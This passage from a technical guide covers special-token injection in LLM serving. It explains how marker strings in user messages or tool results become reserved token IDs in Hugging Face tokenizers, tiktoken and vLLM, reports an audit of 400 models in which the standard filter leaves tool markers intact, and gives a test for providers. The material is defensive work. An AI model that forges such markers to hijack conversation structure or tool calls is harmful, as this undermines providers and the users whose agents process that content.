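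Setting the similarly named `add_special_tokens` to False doesn't filter user input, because a marker typed by a user still becomes its reserved ID. Hugging Face recommends this setting when a program tokenizes a conversation that the template has already formatted, so that the start marker doesn't appear twice.

In tiktoken, setting `disallowed_special` to an empty list turns off the error and encodes special tokens as text. In an example from Gemfury's *tiktoken / core.py*, a copy of an older version of the source code, the end-of-text string becomes the single ID 50256 when parsed and seven ordinary tokens when encoded as text. The first of several fixes listed in the error message is to add the string to `allowed_special`, but this removes a harmless error by letting the string be parsed as a special token.

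The same copy contains a bug in `encode_to_numpy`, a function that returns the IDs in a more compact form. With the error turned off, the normal `encode` function encodes a marker as text, but `encode_to_numpy` parses it as a special token. The changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* lists a fix for that function's special-token handling in version 0.11.0. A provider using an older version could have filtered special tokens in one part of its code and parsed them in another, with the same settings.

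The serving program vLLM has no simple setting for filtering special tokens. In the source code for version 0.16.0, vLLM passes the whole conversation through the chat template to make one prompt, with no separate step for message content. In version 0.17.0, it passes only the settings for truncation, maximum length and added tokens to the tokenizer. It ignores unsupported settings, including `split_special_tokens`, and logs a warning. Zhan and colleagues tested six chat and tool markers in an earlier version, 0.11.0, and all six became reserved IDs in both user messages and tool results. Later versions may differ, so a host should test the one it runs. A host can filter reliably by encoding conversations in its own code and sending vLLM the token IDs, as Zhan and colleagues did in their experiments.

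### The tool markers that the standard setting misses

In a Hugging Face tokenizer, `split_special_tokens` splits only the added tokens flagged `special: true`. The tokenizer keeps a list of added tokens, each flagged `special: true` or `special: false`, and looks for their strings before it splits the rest of the text. By default, it turns each string it finds into a single ID, whichever flag the token has. When `split_special_tokens` is on, the strings of tokens flagged `special: false` still become single IDs.

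Publishers probably set `special: false` for many tool markers on purpose, because a server has to find these markers in the model's output to detect a tool call, and decoders often drop tokens flagged as special. The flag can also be false by accident, since the library's function for adding tokens sets it to false unless the programmer specifies otherwise. When a programmer supplies a new list of extra special tokens, the old ones lose their special status by default, but they remain in the vocabulary and the tokenizer still never splits them.

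Zhan and colleagues surveyed 400 chat models to see how often this matters. They went through the text-generation models on Hugging Face's hub in order of downloads and kept those with a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. For each model, they encoded every added token's string with `split_special_tokens` off and then on. If the string became the same single ID both times, the setting had failed to split it.

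They then counted a token as usable by an attacker only if its ID appeared in the finished prompt when a message contained the token's string, and was absent otherwise. This excludes markers that the template always adds. An attacker could still benefit from inserting another copy of one of these markers, so the true number is probably higher.

The 400 models had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models (64%), the setting left between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers intact, with a median of 4. On four models, the setting also left a role marker intact. The table gives the results for some well-known families.

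| Models | Added tokens left intact | Tool or reasoning markers among them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 | 14 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues' figure of 56.6% comes from a smaller, overlapping sample and a different counting method. Both audits suggest that the standard setting is incomplete for more than half of popular open models. The gap affects tool results, where it is worst for an agent.

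Changing the flag to `special: true` would let the setting split these markers, but the decoder might then drop them from replies and break tool calls. Zhan and colleagues' encoder avoids this conflict because it ignores the flag when encoding content.

### A test for the provider

To test the filter, the provider can put every marker into every input field and check that the content produces no reserved ID. The list of markers should come from the tokenizer, since a list written by hand would probably miss the same tokens as the filter. *Tokenizer*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's Tokenizers library, describes the function `get_added_tokens_decoder`, which returns the added tokens with their IDs. The provider has to add any markers in the base vocabulary separately, such as those of Kimi-K2, because the function returns only added tokens.

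```
reserved = IDs of all added tokens and other template markers

function structure(ids):
    return how often each reserved ID occurs in ids

for field in input_fields:
    expected = structure(prompt_ids(field, "AA pebble BB"))
    for marker in written_names(reserved):
        for middle in [marker, marker + marker, nest(marker)]:
            text = "AA " + middle + " BB"
            ids = prompt_ids(field, text)
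            assert structure(ids) == expected
            assert text in decode(ids)
```

The function `prompt_ids` builds a complete request with the text in the given field, runs it through the production code and returns the IDs the model would receive. The template adds reserved IDs to every request, so the test compares their counts with those for a harmless word. Any extra reserved ID must have come from the content. The function `nest` puts one copy of the marker inside another to catch filters that delete only once. With 20 markers and 6 fields, the test needs 360 requests plus 6 for comparison, and the model doesn't have to answer any of them.

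The last line checks that the tokens decode back to the user's text, with `decode` set to keep special tokens. A provider whose filter strips or rewrites text would compare with the altered text instead. This check alone can't show whether filtering worked, because a reserved ID and the ordinary tokens for the same marker decode to identical characters.

The input fields should include system messages, tool results, tool descriptions and earlier assistant messages. Assistant messages are easy to forget, but a model can write a marker's name in ordinary tokens while explaining code, and the user's program sends that reply back as text with the next question. A server that filters only user messages would turn the name into a reserved ID. If a message can have several text parts, the test should also split a marker between two of them, in case the template joins them.

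Some test failures are harmless. A few tokenizers use added tokens for text such as runs of spaces, and the provider can exempt these tokens after checking each one by hand. Tool descriptions may pass through JSON, which escapes some characters, so the text comparison has to allow for escaping.

The provider should also run the test with the filter switched off and confirm that it fails. Zhan and colleagues similarly verified in their experiments that the unfiltered version of each prompt contained reserved IDs. Adding a few texts with leading spaces, accents and emoji to the test would catch the faulty shortcut their paper describes.

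The provider should run the test automatically before every change to the tokenizer, the template or the serving software. The test should cover each path a request can take, including batch processing and the token-counting endpoint, because a bug like the one in tiktoken can affect one path and not the others.

A host that uses vLLM can get the token IDs from the tokenize endpoint. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *Tell me about the current status of the tokenize endpoint in vllm*, the endpoint applies the chat template as the server does when it generates a reply. The endpoint handles only text, so the host has to test requests with images another way. The host should also compare a few of the endpoint's results with IDs recorded from real requests.

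A simpler check can run on live traffic. After encoding a message's content, the server looks for reserved IDs in the result and rejects the request if it finds any. If an update breaks the filter, users get an error, and the provider finds out about the fault before an attacker can exploit it.

### What a provider could publish

A provider could answer most of the questions that outsiders now have to test for by publishing a short page of documentation. For each model and input field, the page would state whether the API rejects, strips or rewrites special tokens, or encodes them as ordinary text. A promise to "filter" them is too vague for the developer with the tokenizer script, who needs to know whether the string will reach the model. The page should also give the date of the last test and state whether the token-counting endpoint uses the same tokenizer settings as the model's server.

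Publishing the markers would make outside tests much easier, and OpenAI has done this for gpt-oss. However, an attacker who knows a template can imitate it in ordinary text. A provider that wants to keep its template secret could instead reserve one token for testing, with a public name and no function. Anyone could then send ten copies and see whether each adds one token or several. The result would be evidence about the real markers only if the provider handles the test token with the same code and settings.

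An endpoint that returns the token IDs of a message's content exactly as the model receives them would be better still. The provider could keep its template private by leaving out the IDs that the template adds. Customers could then run the same test as the provider on the special-token strings they know, and repeat it whenever the provider announces a new tokenizer or a change in how the API treats special tokens.
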